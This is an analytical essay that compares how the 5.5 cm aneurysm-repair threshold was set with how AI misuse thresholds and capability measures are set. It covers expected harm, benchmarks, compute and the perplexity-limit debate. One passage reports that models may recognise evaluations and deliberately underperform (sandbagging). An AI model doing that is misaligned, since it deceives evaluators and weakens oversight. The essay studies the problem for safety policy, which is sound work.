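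A trial of this design is also least informative near its own threshold. A patient who joins the surveillance group with a 5.4 cm aneurysm will probably pass the threshold and have surgery within months. At that size the trial compares surgery now with surgery slightly later, so even a real benefit from early surgery would be hard to detect. At 4.0 cm the two groups are treated differently for years, but the risk of rupture is very low.

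Only a trial that randomised people to repair at 5.5 cm or at 6.0 cm could settle the matter directly. If 30% of patients died under one policy and 27% under the other, the trial would need about 7,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than twice as many as all four trials enrolled together. Moving the threshold by half a centimetre would probably change mortality by less than that, which would require even more patients.

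### Evidence for repairing large aneurysms

The oldest evidence is Szilagyi's comparison from the 1960s, in which people with large aneurysms lived much longer if they had surgery. Kontopodis and colleagues note that in the same series, surgery also appeared to lengthen the lives of people with aneurysms under 6 cm. Randomised trials later found no such benefit across most of that range, so much of the difference probably arose because surgeons chose healthier patients for surgery. The same bias must have inflated the benefit for large aneurysms, though the gap in survival was wide enough that some of the benefit could easily have been real.

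Rupture rates are more informative. *Prognostic model for survival of patients with abdominal aortic aneurysms* cites a meta-analysis by Parkinson and colleagues of frail patients with unrepaired aneurysms. Each year, 3.5% of aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm ruptured, as did 4.1% of those of 6.1 to 7.0 cm and 6.3% of those above 7 cm. Other reviews give much higher figures for large aneurysms, such as 9.4% a year at 6.0 to 6.9 cm and 24% at 7.0 to 7.9 cm. Risk rises with size in all these estimates, but estimates for the same size differ by a factor of two or more. This range will be hard to narrow because surgeons repair most large aneurysms in healthy people, so the patients left to observe are unusually frail.

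The only randomised comparison of repair with no repair above 5.5 cm is EVAR trial 2, a British trial published in 2005. It enrolled people too ill for open surgery and assigned them to endovascular repair or to medical treatment alone. Repair did not improve their survival. MDedge, a medical news service, reported two criticisms from an editorial by the surgeon Cronenwett: nine patients had ruptures during a long wait for repair, probably because of the delay, and many of those assigned to medical treatment had a repair anyway. Both problems would have hidden some of the benefit of repair. Results in people this ill are also weak evidence for how repair would affect a fit man of 68.

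The best evidence that repairing large aneurysms saves lives comes from trials of screening. In the Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study (MASS), British researchers randomly chose which older men to invite for a scan, and the invited men had about two-fifths fewer deaths from aneurysms over four years. Scanning alone doesn't prevent deaths, so the benefit must have come mostly from repairing the large aneurysms it found. But Wanhainen points out that MASS used a single threshold of 5.5 cm, an earlier screening trial in Chichester used 6.0 cm, and neither trial compared the two. Together these studies make a strong case for repair at some size above 5.5 cm, but they don't establish which size.

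### A break-even rule for surgery

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* states the aim as doctors usually do, which is to repair an aneurysm when the risk of rupture exceeds the risk of repair. Taken literally and applied to the risk of rupture over one year, this rule gives a very high threshold. If 5.8% of patients die from the operation and 90% of ruptures are fatal, a surgeon would wait until the yearly risk of rupture passed 6.4% (5.8% ÷ 0.9).

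That calculation counts only one year of rupture risk and leaves out the later operation that most people who wait will have. The real choice is between operating now and operating later if the aneurysm grows. Let *m* be the share of patients who die from an operation today, *r* the yearly risk of rupture, *T* the average number of years spent waiting, *f* the share of ruptures that are fatal, *q* the share of patients who have surgery later, and *n* the share of those who die from it. Then:

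deaths from operating now = *m*

deaths from waiting = (*r* × *T* × *f*) + (*q* × *n*)

The two are equal when:

*r* = (*m* − *q* × *n*) ÷ (*T* × *f*)

The British trial gives rough values for all of these. Surveillance patients who had surgery waited about 2.9 years, and aneurysms ruptured at 1.0% a year. If 90% of ruptures were fatal, ruptures during the wait would kill 2.6 of every hundred patients. Surgeons later operated on 61% of the group, and 7.1% of those patients died, which adds 4.3 deaths per hundred. Waiting therefore leads to 6.9 deaths per hundred, compared with 5.8 for operating at once. The break-even rupture risk is (5.8 − 4.3) ÷ 2.6, or about 0.6% a year.

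These figures are only illustrative, but they help explain the trial's result. A difference of one death per hundred would be too small to detect among 1,090 people of whom 28% died. It also disappears once we account for when the deaths occur. If a typical patient would otherwise have lived another ten years, one who dies in surgery today loses all ten, one whose aneurysm ruptures halfway through the wait loses about eight and a half, and one who dies from the later operation loses about seven. Patients then lose an average of 0.58 years of life by having surgery now and 0.53 by waiting, so waiting is better by about 18 days. On this measure, the break-even risk doubles to 1.2% a year.

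The same trial therefore gives a break-even risk of 0.6%, 1.2% or 6.4% a year, depending on how the comparison is set up. The result is also sensitive to the inputs, because the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers. The trial's planners assumed 2% for both surgical deaths and yearly ruptures. With those figures and the same waiting time, operating now would lead to 2.0 deaths per hundred patients and waiting would lead to 6.4, so early surgery would have looked like an easy choice.

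The formula also shows that waiting reduces deaths from surgery and rupture only because some patients die of something else before their aneurysm needs repair. If every patient eventually had surgery at the same risk, waiting would delay the surgical deaths without reducing their number, and it would add ruptures. The break-even risk is therefore lower for a healthy man of 62, who will almost certainly live long enough to need the operation, than for a man of 80 with heart disease.

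### Adding quality of life and cost

Health economists make the same comparison with larger models. Most use a Markov model, which tracks an imaginary group of patients year by year as they move between states such as surveillance, recovery from surgery, disability and death. Each move has a probability, and each state has a cost and a weight for quality of life. The model adds up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), counting a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less than one.

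In *Is 5.5 cm Still the Optimal Size Threshold to Treat AAA*, Stone, Columbo and colleagues (2026) modelled a 70-year-old man in average health over ten years. How often aneurysms of a given size rupture is uncertain, so they tested a range of rupture risks to find the one at which immediate repair became worth its cost. At $100,000 per QALY, a common American standard, endovascular repair was worthwhile if at least 2.2% of aneurysms would rupture each year. At $40,000 per QALY, close to the British standard, the break-even risk was 5.0%. It was higher for open surgery at both standards.

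The table sets these break-even risks against the rupture rates from Parkinson and colleagues.

| Operation and value of a QALY | Break-even rupture risk per year | Smallest size band with a rupture rate that high |
|---|---|---|
| Endovascular, $100,000 | 2.2% | 5.5–6.0 cm or smaller |
| Open, $100,000 | 3.4% | 5.5–6.0 cm |
| Endovascular, $40,000 | 5.0% | Above 7 cm |
| Open, $40,000 | 6.8% | None |

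The match is imperfect because the patients in Parkinson's review were frail and the man in the model was not. Using the higher rupture rates from other reviews would lower the thresholds in the $40,000 rows to between 6 and 7 cm. Even so, a health service's willingness to pay can move the threshold by more than a centimetre, and no trial can determine how much it should be willing to pay. Stone and colleagues also tried a rupture risk of 0.4% a year, a recent estimate for aneurysms of 5.0 to 5.5 cm. At that risk, endovascular repair cost $1,233,000 per QALY, and open surgery did more harm than good. Wanhainen co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for his view that surgeons should wait longer.

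In four of the five earlier models that NICE reviewed, however, repair below the usual threshold might be worthwhile in some circumstances, mainly for younger patients. The models dated from 1994 to 2015. Only a 2010 model of endovascular repair gave a clearly unfavourable result, with higher costs and 0.05 fewer QALYs per patient. The committee thought the models too weak to justify changing its recommendations. Two had no probabilistic analysis to show how uncertain their results were, and the 2010 model did not cover thresholds above 5.5 cm.

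In a British model, Chambers and colleagues (2009) used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible scan. At each scan, the model compares the value of operating now with the value of waiting six months and making the best choices from then on. Under this model, immediate open repair was the better choice for some aneurysms of 4.5 to 5.0 cm in reasonably fit patients up to the age of 75. In another British model, Grant and colleagues (2015) calculated a separate best diameter for each patient. Some were below 5.5 cm, but the chance that using them would be cost-effective never exceeded 51%. Tailoring the threshold to the patient makes sense in principle, but the inputs are not yet good enough to show that it helps.

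### Expected harm from AI misuse

Researchers have begun to do similar calculations for AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take up a proposal by Koessler and colleagues (2024) to use expected harm as the common unit for thresholds on misuse. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

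The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, and $25 million of that is due to the model. Harm also depends on who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can use online, lower for one with restricted access, and possibly higher for one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and modify.

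The paper's worked example is cyberattack. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it. Common crimes such as phishing and email fraud account for $49.65 billion of that. The paper compares the total with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California law calls a single incident catastrophic. To stay below that level, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open online access would give.

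The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and present the numbers as illustrations. They are confident only that open access to such a model would cost more than $1 billion a year, which holds even at the bottom of the range for cybercrime costs. That seems fair, but $1 billion is an odd yardstick because the law refers to a single incident, while most of their total comes from many small crimes.

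The $1 billion is also a limit on tolerable harm, whereas a break-even point would weigh the harm prevented against the cost of preventing it. The surgical formula compares deaths from operating with deaths from waiting, but the AI model estimates only the harm from going without safeguards and leaves out what the safeguards cost. On the same figures, a safeguard that halved exposure would prevent about $34 billion of harm a year and be worth having if it cost less than that. The wider field also has unsolved problems in deciding how much risk to accept, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

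The break-even calculation also does not set the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time. No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The researchers say this threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. As with 5.5 cm, people picked a visible and convenient point, and the estimates of harm mainly show that it is sensible.

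For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Help with the hardest stages can therefore raise the risk most. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well, a 10% chance of producing the pathogen and a 10% chance of spreading it, one attempt in 200 succeeds. An AI model that made the planning perfect would double that to one in 100, while one that raised the chance of production from 10% to 50% would multiply it by five.

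Nobody knows the real values, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, no one has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against. Cyber researchers, by contrast, have decades of incident records, and vascular surgeons have counted ruptures in thousands of patients. Anterola and colleagues describe the kind of result that would justify a biological threshold, such as help with the difficult stages doubling the chance of success, but the expert estimates this would require don't yet exist.

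### How safeguards differ from surgery

A developer can remove most safeguards if they turn out to be unnecessary, while a surgeon can't reverse a fatal operation. This changes the form of the calculation. Surgery carries one large risk at the start, whereas a safeguard has a running cost that stops when the developer switches it off. It is worth keeping in any month when:

chance of catastrophe that month × cost of the catastrophe × share of the risk that the safeguard removes > cost of the safeguard that month

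Suppose a misuse filter costs $10 million a month and would prevent half of the catastrophes that would each do $1 trillion of damage. The break-even point is a one in 50,000 chance of such a catastrophe each month. A cheap safeguard against a risk that severe is worth having long before anyone could show that the danger is real.

In AI, the irreversible step is more often releasing a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and strip out the protections, and no one can recall the copies. Surgeons wait partly because they can still operate later. The same reasoning favours an AI developer holding back the weights and starting with tight restrictions, because it can loosen them later.

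A developer also has less reason than a patient to weigh the two risks fairly, because strangers would suffer most of the harm from missing safeguards. If the developer expected to pay for only 1% of the damage in the example, its own break-even chance would be one in 500 a month, a hundred times higher than society's. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors come under pressure to match it. The people who would be harmed also have no chance to consent to the risk, unlike a patient who chooses surveillance.

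Finally, catastrophes don't come in small versions that we can learn from. Surgeons could tolerate some error in the 5.5 cm threshold because ruptures happen one at a time, so researchers can count them and adjust it. A society can't average out the loss of a million people to an engineered virus over other cases. An expected-harm calculation also counts a one in a million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death, though many people would spend more to prevent the first. Cybercrime is a partial exception, since small attacks are common and defenders can learn something from them about larger ones, while the argument applies most strongly to biology, where the evidence is also weakest.

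All of this favours lower thresholds for AI than copying the surgical rule directly would give, but it depends on safeguards being cheap, and some are not. The filter in the example might also block legitimate research worth $490 million a month. The filter's full cost would then be $500 million, and the break-even chance would rise to one in 1,000. The developer would bear some of this cost by losing customers, but much of it would fall on patients who wait longer for a treatment or on companies that never find a flaw in their software.

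Safeguards can add to the harm they are meant to prevent, because a model that can find a way into a computer system can also help the system's owner close it. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit out of their main estimate and acknowledge that the omission matters most for common crimes, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders' use of AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Restricting attackers and defenders equally would lose that protection, but giving vetted defenders access would preserve much of it, provided the vetting works.

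Surgeons who favoured early repair before 1991 argued persuasively that rupture was usually fatal, surgery was getting safer, and patients would grow older and frailer while they waited. All of this was true, but early repair didn't lengthen patients' lives, because its advocates had misjudged the risks of both rupture and surgery. Advocates of early AI safeguards could likewise be right about how terrible a catastrophe would be and still underestimate the downsides of their measures.

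The two sides are partly arguing about different measures. Logging how people use a model is a small burden and a developer can stop at any time, so it makes sense even when the risk is very low. Halting development or closing off a whole field of biology sacrifices far more and needs a stronger case. Each safeguard has its own break-even point, whereas a surgeon has essentially one operation to offer. OpenAI's High and Critical levels already reflect this to some extent, since only Critical requires a halt to development. A developer could go further by setting a separate threshold for each safeguard and publishing the estimate of benefits and drawbacks behind it.

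## What is measured: aortic diameter and AI capability scores

Scans can't show the risk that an aneurysm will burst, so doctors measure its width. As Kleinstreuer and Li explained in *Analysis and computer program for rupture-risk prediction of abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2006), an aneurysm ruptures where the stress in its wall exceeds the wall's strength. Doctors can't routinely measure either in a living patient. Diameter is an indirect sign of the stress and a poorer sign of the strength. But wider aneurysms do rupture more often, and an ultrasound scan is cheap, takes a few minutes and gives much the same result when repeated.

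Small aneurysms sometimes rupture. Kleinstreuer and Li cite research in which 10% to 24% of ruptured aneurysms were 5 cm wide or less, and Wanhainen gives a similar figure, 15% of ruptures below 5.5 cm. Wanhainen explains that this figure is misleading as an argument against a 5.5 cm threshold, because small aneurysms are so common that they account for a fair share of ruptures even though fewer than 0.5% of them rupture. For every ruptured aneurysm below 5.5 cm, more than 200 intact ones measure between 5.0 and 5.5 cm.

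### How the method moves the threshold

A reading of 5.5 cm can correspond to different aortic sizes, depending on how it was taken. On ultrasound, the operator can measure between the inner surfaces of the artery wall or between the outer surfaces, which gives a larger diameter because it includes the wall on both sides. On CT, radiologists usually measure between the outer surfaces and can look for the direction in which the aorta is widest. Wanhainen estimates that 5.5 cm between the inner surfaces on ultrasound corresponds to about 6.0 cm on CT.

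The NHS screening programme measures between the inner walls. On that estimate, a man who reaches its 5.5 cm threshold would measure about 6.0 cm on a hospital's CT scan, so a hospital that applies 5.5 cm to its CT readings operates about half a centimetre earlier. The rupture risk of 0.4% a year for aneurysms of 5.0 to 5.5 cm comes from the NHS programme, so it applies to aneurysms of very roughly 5.5 to 6.0 cm on CT. Wanhainen uses this figure to argue for raising the threshold to at least 6.0 cm in men. If that means 6.0 cm on CT, hospitals that rely on CT would have to wait longer before operating, while the NHS programme would hardly have to change.

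The UK Small Aneurysm Trial measured aortic diameter with ultrasound, while ADAM, the American trial, used CT to decide who could enrol. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* lists this difference among the flaws in the evidence. It doesn't undermine the finding the two trials share, but it means 5.5 cm was probably not quite the same size in both.

Readings also vary when the method stays the same. In the British trial, repeat measurements agreed to within about 0.2 cm, roughly what a small aneurysm grows in a year. An aneurysm that is really 5.4 cm wide could therefore measure anything from 5.2 to 5.6 cm, and chance would determine whether the surgeon recommended an operation now or another scan in three months. Twelve patients in the trial had operations because another scan gave a larger reading. Changing method between scans can cause larger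 errors. If a patient has an ultrasound one year and a CT scan the next, the aneurysm could appear to have grown by half a centimetre when it hasn't changed. Wanhainen would respond to apparently fast growth by measuring again rather than operating.

### Why nothing has replaced diameter

One alternative is to measure the aneurysm relative to the patient. Healthy aortas are about 1.5 to 2.5 cm wide, so a 5.5 cm aneurysm is 2.2 times the normal width in someone with a large aorta and 3.7 times in someone with a small one. Kleinstreuer and Li cite a clinical study that proposed repair at a ratio of 2.2 and considered rupture possible at 3.3. By that standard, the patient with the large aorta would be at the threshold for repair, and the patient with the small one would be well past the ratio for possible rupture. Researchers have also compared the aneurysm with the width of a vertebra in the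 lower back. These ratios are a sensible way to allow for smaller people, including most women, but they add the error of a second measurement. An error of 0.2 cm is under 4% of a 5.5 cm aneurysm but 10% of a 2 cm aorta.

Engineers can also calculate the stress in the wall from a CT scan and the patient's blood pressure. Kleinstreuer and Li describe a general consensus that peak wall stress is the best indicator of rupture, and some studies found that it predicted rupture better than diameter did. But rupture also depends on the strength of the wall, which varies widely. When researchers pulled apart strips cut from aneurysm walls, the strips failed at stresses ranging from 34 to 235 newtons per square centimetre. A calculated stress of 100 newtons per square centimetre would be harmless in the strongest of those walls but far more than the weakest could bear.

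The clot that lines most aneurysms complicates the calculation further. In one set of models, it lowered the peak stress on the wall by 6% to 38%. But walls under a thick clot were about 20% weaker than those under a thin one, possibly because the clot reduces their oxygen supply.

Kleinstreuer and Li combined eight weighted factors, including the diameter ratio, growth rate, wall stress and blood pressure, into one risk score from 0 to 1. They took the weights from earlier studies and surgeons' recommendations. Growth rate had the largest weight, at 0.25, and the diameter ratio had 0.20. A patient whose diameter ratio is in the high-risk band, which scores 0.7, and whose other seven factors are in the lowest band, which scores 0.1, would have a total of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. That is just above 0.2, the level below which they consider the risk very low. A surgeon looking at the diameter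 alone might well operate on the same patient. Kleinstreuer and Li tested the score on four patients.

Four patients are far too few to overturn a rule that rests on trials of more than 3,000. All four trials measured diameter, so the evidence on when to operate is about diameter. A better physical measure would need its own follow-up studies to establish what value should lead to surgery. Until then, a surgeon who used it would not know how large its error was, as they do with diameter.

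### What an AI test score depends on

AI evaluators also use a proxy: they want to know whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, and they record how often it completes test tasks. Some evaluations come fairly close to measuring that help directly. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a study in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare the success rates. This design resembles a small randomised trial and is the nearest thing in AI to a direct measurement of uplift.

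It also has the weaknesses of a small trial. Suppose 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 20 succeed without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +44, so the model might hinder novices or might more than double their chances of success. Recruiting hundreds of people for weeks of laboratory work is expensive, and a developer would have to repeat this for the next model, so most evaluations use automated tests.

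A model's score on an automated test depends heavily on elicitation, which includes the prompts, the tools the model can use, and the scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research, because a single figure would not have described what the models could do. The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that completes a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If an attacker can easily retry, reporting only the 10% understates the risk, much as measuring an aorta between its inner walls gives a smaller diameter than measuring between its outer walls.

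Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. If the questions or their answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. Errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers used for years, offer a way to detect this. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by working out the answers. A model that scored 99% would have to be giving the official wrong answers, most likely because they were in its training data.

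Scanning an aorta does not change its width, but a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at recognising both evaluation and training as they grow more capable. If he is right, the most capable models, which most need careful measurement, will also be the hardest to measure.

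Most of these problems, including weak elicitation, too few attempts and sandbagging, lower the score and make a dangerous model look safe. Once evaluators have ruled out contamination, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a model may also fail at a task it can do. Errors in measuring an aneurysm fall more evenly above and below the true diameter, so a surgeon can average two readings. Averaging a weak elicitation attempt with a strong one would give a worse estimate of what the model can do than the strong attempt alone.

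### What ten more points mean

Aortic diameter is measured on an interval scale, so equal differences in the number represent equal differences in size. Benchmark scores are closer to an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. A model that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 70%, but the ten points could represent a small improvement or a very large one.

A point on MMLU can represent more improvement at one part of the scale than at another. Guessing gives 25%. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. From GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.1 in 2025, the gain was only 3.8 points, from 86.4% to 90.2%. The smaller gain doesn't mean that models improved only a third as much as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because the newer models had few correctly keyed questions left to gain on. Companies have since stopped reporting the score.

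Small gains can also matter a great deal. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which have to succeed, and a benchmark measures success on a single step. A nine-point gain on the benchmark, from 50% to 59%, raises a model's chance of completing the attack from 0.1% to 0.5%. The same gain from 90% to 99% raises it from 35% to 90%.

An ordinal scale is enough for a threshold, which only requires knowing whether a model is above or below it. A safety margin also requires knowing how far below the threshold the model is, which can't be read from an ordinal scale. A surgeon can say that an aneurysm is 0.4 cm below the threshold and estimate how long it will take to get there, but a developer whose model is eight points below a benchmark threshold can't say whether one more round of training would close the gap.

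### Ruling out a threshold by judgement

When a model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can no longer show that the model is below a threshold. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its AI research threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could do little to rule this out, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of its staff. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the process had become more subjective than it would like.

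Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and asking the staff was reasonable. People who work with a model every day notice things that no benchmark covers, such as whether the model recognises that a project is not making progress. But they may disagree about what an entry-level researcher does, and their employer benefits from one answer. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, whereas any competent sonographer can scan the same aorta again. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's evaluation of publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

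### Training compute and combined indices

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the AI measure most like a length. It has a physical unit, the arithmetic operation, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. European law already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The drawback is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, after two years a training run just under a fixed limit achieves what would once have taken nine times as much compute.

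It is also surprisingly hard to agree on what to count. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research, so Westover and Sheffield exclude some activities. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

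A combined index measures the model itself. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) merges many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic uses its own version with internal tests added. The method, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and:

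expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A statistician finds the capability, difficulty and steepness values that best fit all the known scores at once. With a steepness of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, two units 88%, and three units 95%. The gain from 88% to 95% counts as much as the gain from 50% to 73%, which corrects for some of the crowding of scores near the top. Evaluators don't have to run every model on every benchmark, so they can drop old benchmarks and add harder ones, as long as they have run enough models on both.

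Relative to the rate of change, the index is more precise than an ultrasound scan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about five months of progress at the recent pace of the best models, whereas the plus or minus 0.2 cm on an ultrasound scan covers about two years of growth in a small aneurysm. The index's weakness is that it measures general ability on whatever benchmarks went into it, so a score of 160 doesn't show whether the model can help a novice to grow a virus. Equal steps on the index are also equal only in the statistical model. Epoch does estimate its weights from data, which Kleinstreuer and Li did not do for their aneurysm score, but the data are other test results and include no equivalent of ruptures.

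### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a short piece of text. Researchers test it on text it has never seen, recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values of either mean better prediction. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is the best guide to progress overall, because most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of pretraining. Some evidence supports this, as public models that predict text better tend to score higher on benchmarks.

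OpenAI also published its own figures for 13 models, measured on the same internal code, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

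Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He doesn't say where the first limit should be. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. Nobody has yet seen what a model at 0.68 can do, whereas surgeons had seen many 7 cm aneurysms rupture before they argued about 5 cm ones.

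Comparing models from different companies raises the same problem as comparing ultrasound with CT. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and only the second appears to be close to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead easily corrects this. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published figures don't account for this difference, and notes that the set of test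 code was small.

A developer could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate training choices. Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they think such a party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

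### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which welcomes the proposal and gives Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

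The most serious limitation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the following figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
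| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a worse problem for the proposal because it has the lowest loss of the four models but a lower capability score than o1 or o3. Loss therefore doesn't even rank models correctly when their later training differs. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had similar losses but different scores, of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's curve despite being almost three years apart.

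Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would react. Companies could change the loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous than better pretraining. Surgeons did not face this problem, because the threshold for surgery does not affect how an aneurysm grows.

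In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 for the best of these models overall. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave about 52% of the pace, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov corrected for the way each model divides text, and got much the same result on web pages as on code. The real figure could easily be higher, because these companies were free to improve pretraining, and a company barred from doing so would presumably work harder on everything else.

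Half the pace is still a substantial slowdown, and loss has an advantage over a benchmark because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin. Loss makes sense as one measurement among several, which is close to what both companies want. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, and Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

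Neither has said how to combine them, and the rule matters as much as the measurements. Suppose each of three independent measures has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If safeguards are required only when all three indicate danger, the chance of missing a dangerous model rises to 27%. If any one is enough, the chance of a miss falls to 0.1%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27%. Surgeons use the second rule, since pain or fast growth can lead to an operation on an aneurysm of any size.

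## How often to check, and what else should trigger action

The 5.5 cm limit was one part of the policy that the UK Small Aneurysm Trial tested. Patients also had a scan every three or six months, and surgeons operated if an aneurysm became tender or grew quickly. Waiting was safe under all of these rules together, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe for a man with a 4.8 cm aneurysm who never returns for another scan. Ruptures became about twice as common among the trial's patients after active follow-up ended, though the patients were also older by then.

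The schedule also affects how wide the safety margin has to be:

safety margin = fastest likely growth × time between checks + measurement error

Suppose a man's aneurysm measures 5.4 cm but is really 5.6 cm, and it is growing at 1 cm a year. It will be 5.85 cm if his next scan is in three months, and 6.6 cm if it is in a year. The same 5.5 cm threshold therefore allows very different risks depending on how often patients are scanned.

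### Growth rates and scan intervals

The best evidence on schedules comes from the RESCAN project. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates* (Thompson, Brown and colleagues, 2013) pooled the individual records of 15,475 patients from 18 surveillance studies. The project needed individual records because published studies rarely reported how much growth varied between patients, and a schedule has to protect those whose aneurysms grow fastest.

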